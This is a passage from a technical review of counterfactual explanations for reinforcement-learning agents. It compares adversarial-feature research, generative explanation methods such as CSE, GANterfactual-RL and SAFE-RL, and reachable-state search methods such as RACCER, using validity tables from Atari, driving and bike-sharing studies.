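Training a policy to resist small changes can therefore distort what it has learned about its options. Korkmaz argues that this happens in practice, especially to the values of actions the agent does not choose. That could be a problem for counterfactual explanations, since the target action is always one the agent did not choose. The previous section noted that more robust classifiers tend to have more meaningful counterfactuals, but for agents this benefit may come with distorted action values.

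### Could invisible changes exploit real features?

A defender of these counterfactuals can reply that if a faint pattern makes the policy turn right, the policy is sensitive to that pattern, whether or not people like the explanation. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best evidence for this reply, although its experiments concern image classifiers.

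They call any function f of an image a feature. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still agrees on average after an attacker has made the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using any predictive feature, so Ilyas and colleagues expected classifiers to learn many that are easy to disturb and meaningless to people.

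To test this, they took training images from CIFAR-10, which contains small pictures in ten classes, and gave each a slight adversarial change that made a standard classifier assign it to a different class. They then relabelled each image with that wrong class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". A new classifier trained only on these images still got 63.3 per cent of unaltered test images right, compared with 95.3 per cent after normal training and 10 per cent by guessing. In a harsher version, every class received one fixed wrong label, so that relying on visible features would lead to the wrong answer, and accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The adversarial changes must have contained patterns that help to distinguish cats from dogs.

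If agents learn such patterns too, an unreadable counterfactual may be more faithful than a readable one. Ilyas and colleagues conclude more generally that when a model relies on features people cannot interpret, an explanation that shows only those they can leaves out part of what the model uses.

Other researchers question whether these patterns are so separate from what people see. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a faint change near a ghost in Pac-Man might flip the agent's action by disrupting whatever the network uses to detect ghosts. The flip would then be related to the ghost, though nobody could tell from the image. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are as useful as ordinary features, because if they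 were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

Ilyas and colleagues also accept that some adversarial examples may have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to find these. The method attacks one classifier and runs the altered image through four others with the same design and training but different random starting parameters. If the four classifiers' outputs change about as much as they would for a real change of class, the attack has probably used a pattern in the data. If they barely change, the attack has found what the paper calls an "adversarial bug", a flaw specific to the attacked network.

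Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the permitted change was small. With larger changes, most attacks used patterns in the data. This weakens the defence of the nearest counterfactual, because a search for the smallest change covers the range where bugs are most common. A bug is a real property of one network, but retraining that network from a different random start would probably remove it, so it is weak evidence of what the network learned to use from the task.

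### Directions shared across policies and games

For agents, the closest evidence to that of Ilyas and colleagues comes from Korkmaz's *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (2021). (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of an environment, here a single game.) Korkmaz computed a small adversarial change in one state and added the same change to every frame of another playthrough. If the change had exploited a peculiarity of the first state, it should have done little harm elsewhere. Korkmaz then took changes computed in one game and applied them to another.

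The table shows the damage on a scale where 0 is the agent's normal score and 1 is the score it gets by always choosing the worst action. In each pair, the first number comes from a method that favours sparser changes, and the second comes from Carlini and Wagner's attack.

| Game | Change from the same game | Change from a different game | Random noise of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.05 |
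| Road Runner | 0.96 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Crazy Climber | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.04 | 0.05 |
| James Bond | 0.61 / 0.02 | 0.91 / 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Bank Heist | 0.76 / 0.12 | 0.50 / 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Time Pilot | 0.52 / 0.23 | 0.31 / 0.02 | 0.03 |

Changes can carry over from one game to another, but how well they do so depends heavily on the method used to find them. With the sparser method, a change from one state did far more harm than noise in every game, even when it came from a different game. With Carlini and Wagner's attack, changes carried over well to other states in three or four of the games, but changes from a different game had a large effect only in Pong and Road Runner and a moderate one in James Bond.

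Some of the changes also pushed the policy consistently towards one action. In Crazy Climber, 71 per cent of the altered choices switched to the same action, and in James Bond 35 per cent did. Korkmaz takes this as evidence that the change corresponds to a feature the policy uses to choose that action. Agents trained to resist attacks were also vulnerable. In Pong, a change computed on an ordinary agent made one of these agents lose its entire score. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) adds that such training shifts a policy's sensitivity from fine speckle towards broader, smoother variations in the image.

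These results suggest that some adversarial changes are more than accidents of one frame, but they don't show that the agents use the shared directions in ordinary play. A change that ruins play in both Crazy Climber and Pong is unlikely to represent anything as specific as the position of a ball. It may reflect how such networks process images in general. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) interprets the sharing as a sign that the policies have learned an approximately linear structure. This would explain the sharing because adding the same change to any input of a linear function shifts its output by the same amount.

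There is also a difference between being sensitive to something and having acted because of it. Suppose the policy's preference for left over right is a weighted sum of the inputs, and v is some direction in which a frame can change. The contribution of v to the difference between two frames is

(sensitivity to v) × (difference between the frames along v)

Korkmaz's experiments measure the first factor. If frames in ordinary play hardly vary along v, the second factor is close to zero, and v explains almost none of the agent's actual choices, even if changes along v could easily overturn them. The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is more informative about the second factor, because their new classifier could succeed on unaltered images only if the invisible patterns vary from one ordinary image to another and carry information about the class. In a comparable test for agents, researchers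 would alter frames until the policy chose a different action, train a second network to imitate the altered choices, and check whether that network could play the ordinary game.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have had a similar argument about feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs. A popular method uses Shapley values, which come from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all orders. The difficulty is what to assume about the inputs still hidden.

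For example, a model might take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and output x₁. In the data, the inputs are always equal, and they are both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is ½ above its average, and the method has to divide that ½ between the inputs.

An observational approach fills in hidden inputs with values that fit the known ones. If x₂ is 1, x₁ must be 1 too, so x₂ gets credit whenever it comes first, and each input ends up with ¼. An interventional approach sets x₂ to 1 and lets x₁ vary as usual, even if this creates combinations that never occur. Changing x₂ alone doesn't change the output, so x₁ gets the full ½ and x₂ gets nothing.

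Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum defended the interventional approach in *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (2020). They argued that an explanation should describe what the model computes from its inputs, and that an input the model ignores should receive no credit. The usual objection is that this approach judges a model by its response to impossible inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues concluded in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice between the interventional and observational approaches depends on the application. They preferred the interventional approach for explaining how a credit model arrives at its score. For biological discovery they preferred the observational approach, because scientists want to know which quantities carry information in the world, including those a particular model leaves out.

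Pong has almost the same structure as the example with two inputs. Let x₁ be the height of the opponent's paddle and x₂ the height of the ball, and suppose the agent follows only the paddle. The two nearly always move together, so an observational method would attribute much of the agent's behaviour to the ball. A counterfactual search restricted to realistic frames would have the same problem, since a realistic frame with a lower ball will usually have a lower paddle too. A viewer would probably conclude that the agent follows the ball. To discover the mistake, someone has to move the ball and paddle independently, which creates a situation the standard game does not produce.

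However, allowing unrealistic inputs also allows the faint noise that flips almost any policy. Both the motionless opponent and the noise show how the model actually responds. The motionless opponent is more informative because it breaks one known relationship between two things that vary throughout every game, and the agent's failure against it fits a specific account of how the agent normally plays.

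### What a developer and a user each need

Whether an unnatural flip is a good explanation depends on who will use it. A developer looking for weaknesses should want to see every flip, even those nobody can interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that an attacker might paint marks on a road to confuse a self-driving car, and a developer needs to know about such a weakness even if it has never affected an ordinary journey. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list defending against attacks and improving policies among the main uses of explanations. For these purposes the smallest change is often the most useful, because it shows how little it takes to make the agent fail.

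A user who asks why the agent turned left wants to know which facts about the situation made the difference. Even if adding a faint pattern to the frame would have made the agent turn right, the pattern's absence is a poor explanation. The pattern is also absent from nearly all the frames in which the agent does turn right, so its absence cannot distinguish this frame from those. A ghost in the right-hand corridor, which appears in only some frames, is a better explanation if the agent's choices vary with it, because the user can then predict what the agent will do next time.

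Some strange reasons also meet this standard. Most users would be surprised that the Pong agent depends on the opponent's paddle, but the paddle's height varies during play and the agent's moves vary with it. "It moved down because the opponent moved down" is therefore a good explanation, and more useful than a plausible one about the ball.

The hard case, described by Ilyas and colleagues, is when an invisible pattern does vary from frame to frame and guide ordinary decisions. The user's question then has a true answer that the user cannot understand, and a counterfactual that shows only the ghost leaves out part of that answer. A better search cannot fix this. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that developers who want explanations to be both faithful and meaningful must train models to rely on features people can recognise.

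## Do generated game images show what changes the agent's action?

Someone who has to explain an existing agent usually cannot retrain it to rely on recognisable features, but they can restrict the search to images that look like the game. Researchers do this with generative networks, which learn from thousands of example frames to produce new ones. A ghost may have moved or vanished in the new frame, but a viewer can still recognise the game and compare the frame with the original. Saulières found only five methods that explain agents through counterfactual states, and three of them use generative networks.

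Each generated image comes with a claim, for example that the agent would have turned right in this situation. Such claims are often false, according to the published validity figures.

### Redrawing a frame from different action probabilities

Olson and colleagues developed the earliest of these methods for agents that take images as input, which later papers call CSE (Counterfactual State Explanations). It splits a frame into the probabilities the agent assigns to its actions and a description of the scene that contains no information about the agent's action. Replacing the probabilities and recombining the two parts should produce the same scene, altered only in the details that the agent's choice depends on.

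An encoder E compresses the frame s into a short list of numbers, E(s). A second network, the discriminator D, predicts the agent's action from those numbers. Training improves D's predictions and at the same time adjusts E to make D as uncertain as possible, which amounts to maximising

H(D(E(s)))

H is entropy, which is highest when D gives every action the same probability. If this works, nobody could tell from E(s) what the agent is about to do.

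A generator G then rebuilds the frame from E(s) and the agent's action probabilities π(s). Its training minimises the error

‖s − G(E(s), π(s))‖²

Suppose an agent in Space Invaders moves left mainly when a shot is falling on its right. The shot would reveal the action, so the encoder has to drop it. G can then restore the shot only by inferring it from a high probability of "left". If the probability of "right" is high instead, G should leave the shot out or draw it somewhere else.

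To request a new action, Olson and colleagues look inside the agent for realistic action probabilities. They argue that the agent may never give an action a probability of 100 per cent, so using that value could give G an unfamiliar input and make it draw an unrealistic frame. The agent's network turns a frame into an internal code (32 numbers for their Space Invaders agents), and its last layers turn that code into action probabilities. Another network, a Wasserstein autoencoder, is trained to compress these codes further and restore them. It also keeps the compressed values w close to a simple known distribution, so that values near a familiar one usually decode to something the agent could produce.

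Gradient descent then starts from w₀, the compressed code of the query state, and looks for the solution to

minimise ‖w − w₀‖² subject to a′ being the agent's most probable action once w is decoded

In practice, a penalty replaces the condition. G takes E(s) and the action probabilities at the solution as input and generates the counterfactual state.

This method applies the search from the first section to the agent's internal code instead of the pixels. No step adjusts individual pixels to change the agent's action, so the method can't produce an adversarial example in the usual way. But the search only shows that the agent's last layers would choose a′ given the new code. Nothing in the training makes the finished frame produce that code when the agent processes it, and Huber and colleagues suggest this as one reason the method so often fails to change the action. Olson and colleagues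 themselves report that many target actions left the image unchanged, and one of their images contains two submarines where there should be one.

### What the policy's own probability can show

Olson and colleagues warn that it is misleading to score a generated frame by the probability the policy gives to the target action on that frame, because adversarial examples also get high probabilities.

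The warning applies only to high scores. If the agent still turns left in a frame meant to make it turn right, the caption is wrong, even if the picture looks convincing. Validity, too, can rule out explanations but not confirm them.

### Treating each action as a kind of image

GANterfactual-RL, the method of Huber and colleagues, is based on networks that turn a photograph of a horse into one of a zebra while leaving the background unchanged. The method groups game frames by the action the agent takes in them, such as going left or going right, and the generator learns to convert a frame from one group to another.

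The generator G receives a frame s and a target action a′. A discriminator with two outputs judges the result: D_src scores how much the frame looks like a real one, and D_cls estimates which action the agent would take in it. Training pushes G to minimise three terms:

| Term | Formula | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | −D_src(G(s, a′)) | 1 |
| Classification | −log D_cls(a′ \| G(s, a′)) | 1 |
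| Reconstruction | ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁ | 10 |

The adversarial term rewards realistic frames, and the classification term rewards frames that D_cls associates with the target action. The reconstruction term measures how much the original frame differs from the one G produces when it converts the new frame back to the original action a.

None of the formulas contains the policy π. D_cls learns to imitate the agent from frames labelled with the agent's choices, so the method works with any agent whose choices can be recorded. However, G learns to produce frames that D_cls assigns to the desired action, and the real agent may respond to them differently. The reconstruction term is also looser than the distance d(s, s′) in the definition of a counterfactual, because it compares the original frame with the one G produces when it converts the changed frame back. The term doesn't penalise a large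 change if G can undo it, which G might do by storing the missing details in faint pixel values.

The training frames strongly affect the results. A good agent repeats a few routes and uses some actions far more than others. Huber and colleagues therefore made each agent take a random action a fifth of the time, collected 400,000 frames per agent, removed duplicates from the Pac-Man frames and evened out the number of frames per action. Without this cleaning, validity for one Pac-Man agent fell from 59 to 45 per cent. The method has since spread beyond games, and Gajcin and colleagues adapted it to non-image inputs for their bike-sharing study.

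### How often the caption is true

Huber and colleagues compared the two methods on three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and on two Space Invaders agents that Olson and colleagues had trained. One of the Space Invaders agents could not see the laser cannon it controls at the bottom of the screen. The table gives the validity of each method.

| Agent | Actions | CSE | GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
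| Pac-Man, standard rewards | 5 | 28% | 59% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded only for power pills | 5 | 20% | 49% |
| Pac-Man, rewarded for staying alive | 5 | 20% | 46% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 6 | 18% | 70% |
| Space Invaders, cannon hidden | 6 | 17% | 53% |

The agent therefore doesn't take the action named in the caption for between 72 and 83 per cent of the CSE images. Four of the five CSE scores are close to chance. If the target actions were spread evenly and had no influence on the agent, its action would still match the target 20 per cent of the time with five actions and 17 per cent with six. Saulières reproduces a CSE image from the game Ms. Pac-Man whose caption says that the agent moves left, but the Ms. Pac-Man character is missing from the image.

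GANterfactual-RL does much better, but for two of the three Pac-Man agents, more than half its captions are also false, and a viewer can't tell which ones from the pictures. It generates each image in about a hundredth of a second, whereas CSE took six seconds on average for the normal Space Invaders agent. Anyone who shows these images to people could first run them through the agent and discard those with false captions, which would take very little computation.

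The surviving images would still mix visible changes with invisible ones. According to the sparsity scores, GANterfactual-RL altered 27 per cent of the colour values in a typical frame for the standard Pac-Man agent, and 55 per cent for the agent rewarded for staying alive. Erasing one ghost would alter perhaps 1 per cent of them. The proximity scores of 0.997 and 0.995 mean the average change over the whole frame was about one unit out of 255. The values that did change therefore moved by two or three units on average, so most of these changes must be too faint to notice.

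Changes this small can affect the agent's action. Huang and colleagues made agents perform worse with even smaller changes, but they used the agent's own network to compute the direction of each one. Random noise of similar strength usually has little effect. The faint changes in a GANterfactual-RL image fall somewhere between these two cases, since they come from training against an imitation of the agent. Some of them also disappear when the frame is shrunk and converted to greyscale before it reaches the agent. To measure how much the rest contribute, one could restore every faintly altered pixel to its original value and run the agent again.

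Some evidence suggests that the visible changes reflect the agent too. In the examples that Huber and colleagues show, both methods sometimes change the laser cannon for the normal agent, but neither moves it for the agent that cannot see it, even when the target action is the opposite of the original one. This is a real difference between the two policies, and it shows up across many images even if many of the individual captions are false. It may also explain why CSE, despite its low validity, helped people identify the flawed agent in Olson and colleagues' user study. But noticing that an object never changes is easier than working out what a particular change to it would do.

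### Testing the agent on a frozen game

These validity scores have another weakness. The agents read four successive frames, because a single frame does not show which way anything is moving. A ghost approaching Pac-Man and one moving away can be in the same spot in the latest frame, and only the earlier frames distinguish them.

Both methods generate only one frame. When Huber and colleagues collected their data, they kept only the latest of the four frames the agent receives, reasoning that it generally influences the agent most. To test a generated frame, they gave the agent four copies of it. These copies show a game in which nothing moves, which is rare in real play, and the agent may respond differently to a moving game with the same latest frame.

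This could distort validity in either direction. An agent that would have turned right in a moving version of the generated scene may do something else when everything stands still, so a good counterfactual counts as a failure. If an agent tends to turn right whenever nothing moves, it would also turn right on four copies of the unedited frame, so the edit counts as a success even though the freeze caused the turn. Running the unedited frame through the same procedure would separate the effect of the edit from that of the freeze. Adding the generated frame to the three real frames before it would not solve the problem, because a ghost would then vanish between one frame and the next.

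Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) point out in *SAFE-RL* that using a single frame also affects training. The agent chose its action after reading four frames, but the discriminator has to learn that choice from one. Two nearly identical frames can carry different labels because the ghost was approaching in one case and retreating in the other, and the discriminator cannot learn the difference.

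### A generator that draws four frames

The method of Samadi and colleagues, also called SAFE-RL, generates all four frames together, so that objects can move consistently from one to the next. It also uses a saliency map m, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 according to how strongly it influences the agent. Two terms in the training make use of the map:

‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖₁ and ‖m′ − M(s′)‖₁

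In the first term, ⊙ multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, so the term penalises changes most where the agent's network is least sensitive. The generator also outputs a saliency map m′ for its new frames, and the second term compares m′ with M(s′), the map that the agent's network actually produces for them.

SAFE-RL also drops the imitation of the agent and asks the policy itself, through the term

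−log π(a′ | s′)

This term falls as the policy's probability for the target action rises, so it turns the score that Olson and colleagues warned about into a training goal. It rewards the generator for any pixel pattern that raises the probability, including patterns that an attacker would use. The other terms limit such patterns but don't exclude them. The discriminator penalises frames that look unrealistic, but a faint pattern may not make a frame look unrealistic. The saliency term confines changes to the regions that influence the agent most, but a small attack would work best in those regions too.

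Samadi and colleagues tested the three methods in two driving simulations and three Atari games. In each environment they used agents trained with three learning algorithms, and the table gives the lowest and highest validity among those agents.

| Environment | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 81–100% | 74–78% | 99–100% |
| Roundabout | training failed | 28–82% | 60–100% |
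| Pong | 71–96% | 66–85% | 94–100% |
| Space Invaders | 71–100% | 30–35% | 46–57% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 76–100% | 25–41% | 39–43% |

SAFE-RL nearly always produced the target action on the highway and in Pong. In the two games that Huber and colleagues used, it failed about half the time or more, even though the agent now received four different frames. So the frozen game cannot be the only reason for low validity.

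It is also unclear how much the extra frames helped. For one highway agent, Samadi and colleagues switched off both saliency terms, which left a four-frame generator trained directly on the policy. Its validity was 77 per cent, against 74 per cent for GANterfactual-RL. Adding the term that predicts the new saliency map raised validity to 95 per cent, and adding both terms raised it to 100 per cent. Most of the improvement on that agent therefore came from the saliency terms, which use information from inside its network.

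CSE has the strangest figures in the table. It scored 17 to 28 per cent in Huber and colleagues' tests but 71 to 100 per cent here, on the same two games with different agents. Samadi and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to overfitting, since the generated frames showed repeated scenes. A method can achieve perfect validity by returning much the same picture for "left" whatever the query state, if that picture reliably makes the agent go left, but a viewer would learn nothing about the query state from it.

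Realism scores don't detect this failure either. Samadi and colleagues measured realism with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is lower for a closer match. For one Space Invaders agent, CSE scored 0.18 and SAFE-RL 7.13, so the repeated scenes were better on both validity and realism. The failure showed in their distance from the query state. In the two Ms. Pac-Man cases with perfect validity, CSE's average change to the frame was about ten times as large as SAFE-RL's.

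### What the better images look like

In a Pong frame from Samadi and colleagues, the agent moves its paddle down. When SAFE-RL draws a new ball closer to the paddle, the agent moves up instead. For the same frame, CSE produces two paddles, fades the ball and changes the score from 7–0 to 7–1. The SAFE-RL image is the better explanation because it links the agent's move to the ball's position. Its new ball also resembles the fake ball in Huang and colleagues' attack on Pong, so the same kind of edit can serve as an explanation or an attack.

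The highway images are harder to interpret. In one query state, the agent accelerates. To make it change to the left lane, SAFE-RL adds cars in front and to the right. To make it change to the right lane, it adds cars in front and to the left, and to make it brake, it surrounds the agent with cars in every lane. Samadi and colleagues infer that the policy is rational, because the changes that alter its decisions are sensible.

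The images don't fully support that conclusion. A generator trained on this agent's driving learns what traffic tends to look like when the agent brakes, and it may draw the whole scene, including cars that the policy ignores. When four cars appear at once, the viewer cannot tell whether one of them would have been enough to make the agent brake. The viewer could make the same mistake as the loan applicant in Freiesleben's example, who concludes that gender mattered because it changed along with income.

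In the same query state, the car is already at top speed, and the policy gives equal probability to "faster" and the target action "idle", which keeps the current speed and lane. Almost any change could therefore make "idle" the more likely action. SAFE-RL fills the right-hand lane with a car, and a viewer who doesn't know the probabilities were equal will probably think that car is an important reason for choosing "idle".

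Even with the saliency map, SAFE-RL's edits extend beyond a few objects. It altered 49 to 58 per cent of the pixels in the highway frames and 56 to 57 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, but only 14 to 20 per cent in Space Invaders.

### World models and diffusion models

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, trained a second model to run backwards. The user names the action they expected, the ordinary model predicts its result, and the reverse model generates the earlier state from

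Pr(sₜ | sₜ₊₁, aₜ)

which is the probability of a state given the action taken in it and the state that followed. The generated image is meant to show what the world should have looked like for the agent to prefer the user's action.

Strictly, though, the formula describes states from which that action leads to that result. It reflects the agent's preferences only because the reverse model trains on the agent's own play, where the policy chose most of the actions. Singh and colleagues tested the images on people, who got better at identifying why an agent had failed, but they don't report how often the agent takes the expected action in the generated state.

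Their test also made the task easier for the reverse model. Singh and colleagues deliberately overtrained each agent to make coffee in a single unchanging kitchen, so that it would fail when they moved, blocked or removed an object. The generated image then had to show little more than that familiar kitchen. The task would be harder with an agent trained in many kitchens, because many different earlier states could fit the same action and result.

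For image classifiers, researchers have largely moved on to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise from it in many small steps. *FiRe* (2026) describes several such methods. One uses the classifier's gradients to steer the noise removal towards the desired class. Another, called ACE, starts with an adversarial example for the classifier and passes it through a diffusion model, which replaces much of the meaningless pattern with recognisable changes. The change a viewer sees may therefore differ from the one that flipped the classifier's output, so someone has to check that the finished image still flips it.

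### Choosing the edit before looking at the action

All of these methods start with a target action and generate an image to match. Another approach is to start with an edit that has a clear meaning and see what the agent does. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) includes examples from Atari games. Removing one shark from a frame of Seaquest changes the agent's action from moving down and firing to moving down and to the right. In the racing game Enduro, removing the cars on the agent's left makes it steer left instead of right.

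The caption is true by construction, since someone writes it after observing the action. Nobody searches for an edit that changes the action, so the edit isn't selected because it exploits a weakness in the network. However, the user cannot ask for a particular action, and the edit may have no effect.

Several recent studies of driving models apply this method to camera images. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) automates the choice of edit. An object detector lists what is in the scene, a vision-language model proposes one change from a fixed set of types, and the driving model runs again with all its other inputs unchanged. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a driving model named as its reason, and compares the resulting change in the planned path with the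 change caused by blanking the cameras.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) cut a pedestrian out of each camera image, filled the gap with matching background, and checked the edits. A separate object detector found the pedestrian in every original image but in only 8.5 per cent of the edited ones. Filling-in can leave traces that affect a driving model, so they also pasted filled-in patches onto empty road. These patches had 5 to 17 per cent of the effect of removing a pedestrian. As a comparison, they darkened each image to resemble night, which should not alter the correct plan.

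One study tested six driving models on 246 scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path. In just 4 to 23 per cent of scenes, removing the pedestrian moved the planned path more than darkening the image did. The study also examined 787 cases, some with an artificially raised speed, in which the path planned without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of that person. In just 15 of these cases, the pedestrian's presence both shifted the path and increased its distance from the person by at least half a metre.

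The test is limited because the models planned 2.5 seconds ahead from recorded images and never drove the car, and one of the six had trained only in simulation. Still, the result is directly relevant to generated explanations. A picture of the empty road with the caption "without the pedestrian, the car would have driven on" would look convincing and would pass a validity check, because the model does plan to drive on when the road is empty, but in most of the 787 cases it also planned to drive on with the pedestrian there.

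## Does it help to show only states the agent could reach?

A generated image can look like the game but show a situation that the game would never produce. One way to avoid this is to take counterfactual states from the environment itself and consider only reachable states, which are those its rules can produce from a given starting point.

*ACTER* illustrates the problem with a car that crashes on a simulated highway. Two counterfactual states each show the car in a different lane, where it would not have crashed. But another vehicle was blocking the way into the left lane, so the car could only have moved right. Nobody can tell this from the two pictures without knowing what happened before the crash.

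Searching only reachable states also rules out one way of producing adversarial examples. The search chooses actions and the game renders the resulting frame, so the search cannot add faint noise along the walls of a maze.

### Three costs of a path

*RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) searches for a sequence of actions A that leads from the query state x to a state x′ in which the policy π chooses the target action a′. It gives each sequence three scores, all of which are better when lower.

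Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence:

R(x, A) = length of A

Stochastic certainty allows for chance events along the way. Despite its name, it measures how often the sequence fails to bring about the target action:

S(x, A, a′) = 1 − P[π(x′) = a′], where x′ is the state that A leads to

The method estimates this by replaying the sequence several times. If eight of ten replays end with the policy choosing a′, the penalty is 0.2. *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin, 2025) gives the example of a treatment with a 10 per cent chance of curing a patient completely and a 50 per cent chance of helping enough for the patient to go home. If the treatment fails and someone asks why the patient is still in hospital, an explanation that shows a complete cure would make the treatment seem more effective than it is.

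Fidelity measures how typical the sequence is of the agent:

F(x, A) = 1 − p(a₁|s₁) · p(a₂|s₂) · … · p(aₙ|sₙ)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the states along the path and a₁ to aₙ the actions taken in them. The method calculates each p from the agent's own estimates of future reward, Q(s, a), with a softmax, which turns the estimates into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p(a|s) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ_b exp Q(s, b)

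Suppose an agent needs either a red or a blue key to open a door and always prefers the blue one. It would be misleading to explain that the agent would have gone to the door if it had picked up the red key, because this agent doesn't pick up red keys. (Fidelity in this sense concerns only the path, so it is narrower than faithfulness.)

The formula only roughly describes what an agent does. Many agents always take the action with the highest estimate, but the softmax gives every other action some probability. The product also shrinks with each step, so both fidelity and reachability penalise long paths. Three actions with a probability of 0.5 each give a penalty of 0.875.

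### Searching the tree of possible futures

The search adds up the three costs, with equal weights in the experiments, and builds a tree of possible futures. The tree begins with the query state alone. In each round, the search walks down from there and at every state n takes the action a with the highest value of

V(n, a) + C · √(ln N(n) / N(n, a))

V(n, a) is the average score of the states reached so far after taking action a in state n, where a lower cost gives a higher score. N(n) is the number of visits to state n, N(n, a) is the number of times the search has tried a there, and C sets the weight of the second term. That term is large for actions the search has rarely tried, which keeps the search from settling on the first promising path. At the end of a branch, the search tries every available action, scores the resulting states and updates the averages back up to the query state.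 After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the policy does not choose a′ and returns the lowest-cost state left.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared this method with GANterfactual-RL in two small worlds. In one, an agent on a five-by-five grid has to line up with a dragon and shoot it. Trees and walls block the agent's path and can reappear after the agent cuts them down. In the other, an agent crosses a frozen lake where a step may fail.

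| | Dragon: GANterfactual-RL | Dragon: RACCER | Lake: GANterfactual-RL | Lake: RACCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests answered | 100% | 75% | 100% | 81% |
| Validity | 58% | 100% | 46% | 100% |
| States that count as realistic | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed | 19% | 11% | 61% | 14% |

RACCER has perfect validity because it discards every state that fails the validity check, a filter GANterfactual-RL lacks. Gajcin and Dusparic acknowledge that the comparison also puts GANterfactual-RL at a disadvantage because it was designed for images.

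Passing a realism check does not show that the agent could reach a state. In the frozen lake, any state with an agent and a goal counted as realistic, so every generated state passed. Yet their average reachability score was the worst possible, which a state receives when a search of up to 20 actions from the query state does not find it.

RACCER left 123 of the 500 requests in the dragon world unanswered. In 80 of these, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never needs to move left, so a user who asks why it did not go left gets no counterfactual. The obvious answer is that it would have gone left if the dragon had been on the left, but the agent cannot move the dragon, so the search cannot find that state. Coverage also fell sharply, to 44 per cent of requests, for a poorly trained agent on the lake,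 which is the kind of agent a developer is most likely to need explained.

When the search does find an answer, it may only show what the agent is about to do. In the earlier example, the taxi is on its passenger's square and picks the passenger up. If a user asks why it didn't drive south, the shortest and most typical path to a state in which it does may be to complete the pick-up first. The explanation would then be that the taxi would have driven south if the passenger had already been on board. This is true and the state is reachable, but the user learns little beyond what happens next. A state with the passenger waiting somewhere else would be more informative, but to reach it the taxi would have to carry the passenger there and drive back, which a good policy would hardly ever do.

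### Changing the future or the past

Gajcin distinguishes forward counterfactuals, which start from the present state, from backward ones, which start from a state k steps earlier. If a bank refuses a loan, a forward counterfactual is that it would approve the loan in future if the applicant had a higher income. A backward one is that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been higher.

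Two later variants of RACCER follow this distinction. RACCER-Advance searches for future actions that lead from the query state to a different decision. RACCER-Rewind returns to an earlier state and searches for different past actions that would have led to a different decision now. A backward search cannot simply show the agent's next move. It also better suits the question "why did it do that?", since people who ask this usually want to know what caused the decision.

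Both variants replace the tree with an evolutionary algorithm. It keeps a population of action sequences, combines and alters them at random, and favours those that no other sequence beats on all three costs. This saves time and removes the need to choose weights.

Gajcin and colleagues compared all three versions with GANterfactual-RL on the simulated bike-sharing scheme from the first section. Each state has 38 features, including the number of bikes at each of the five stations, the weather and the type of day. They chose 100 query states from 306, favouring those in which the policy's best and worst actions differed most in value. Each method found a counterfactual for 99 per cent of these states.

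| | GANterfactual-RL | RACCER (tree search) | RACCER-Advance | RACCER-Rewind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training beforehand | More than half a day | None | None | None |
| Time per explanation | Under a millisecond | 191 seconds | 35 seconds | 71 seconds |
| States that obey the three capacity rules | 82% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Features changed, out of 38 | 26 | 12 | 22 | 23 |

The three capacity rules are a weak test because they do not cover whether the weather is possible for the time of year, whether the total number of bikes adds up, or whether a station's recorded shortage fits its recorded demand. At most 82 per cent of the generated states could therefore occur, and the true share may be far lower. The search methods' states pass automatically because they come from a simulator that obeys the rules.

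The comparison was also lenient, because it counted a change in any part of an action (the source station, the destination or the number of bikes) as a different decision. A counterfactual state in which the policy sends nine bikes instead of ten would count as a success, though few operators would ask for an explanation of that difference.

The tree search is slow because there are so many possible actions. Five sources, five destinations and ten quantities make 250 combinations, and the tree gains a branch for each one at every state it expands. With 300 rounds, the search can barely reach two moves ahead along every branch. That may be why the states it found differed from the query state in fewer features than those found by the other two variants. Gajcin also concluded from an earlier study of the bike scheme that RACCER struggles with large action spaces.

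### Changing named facts

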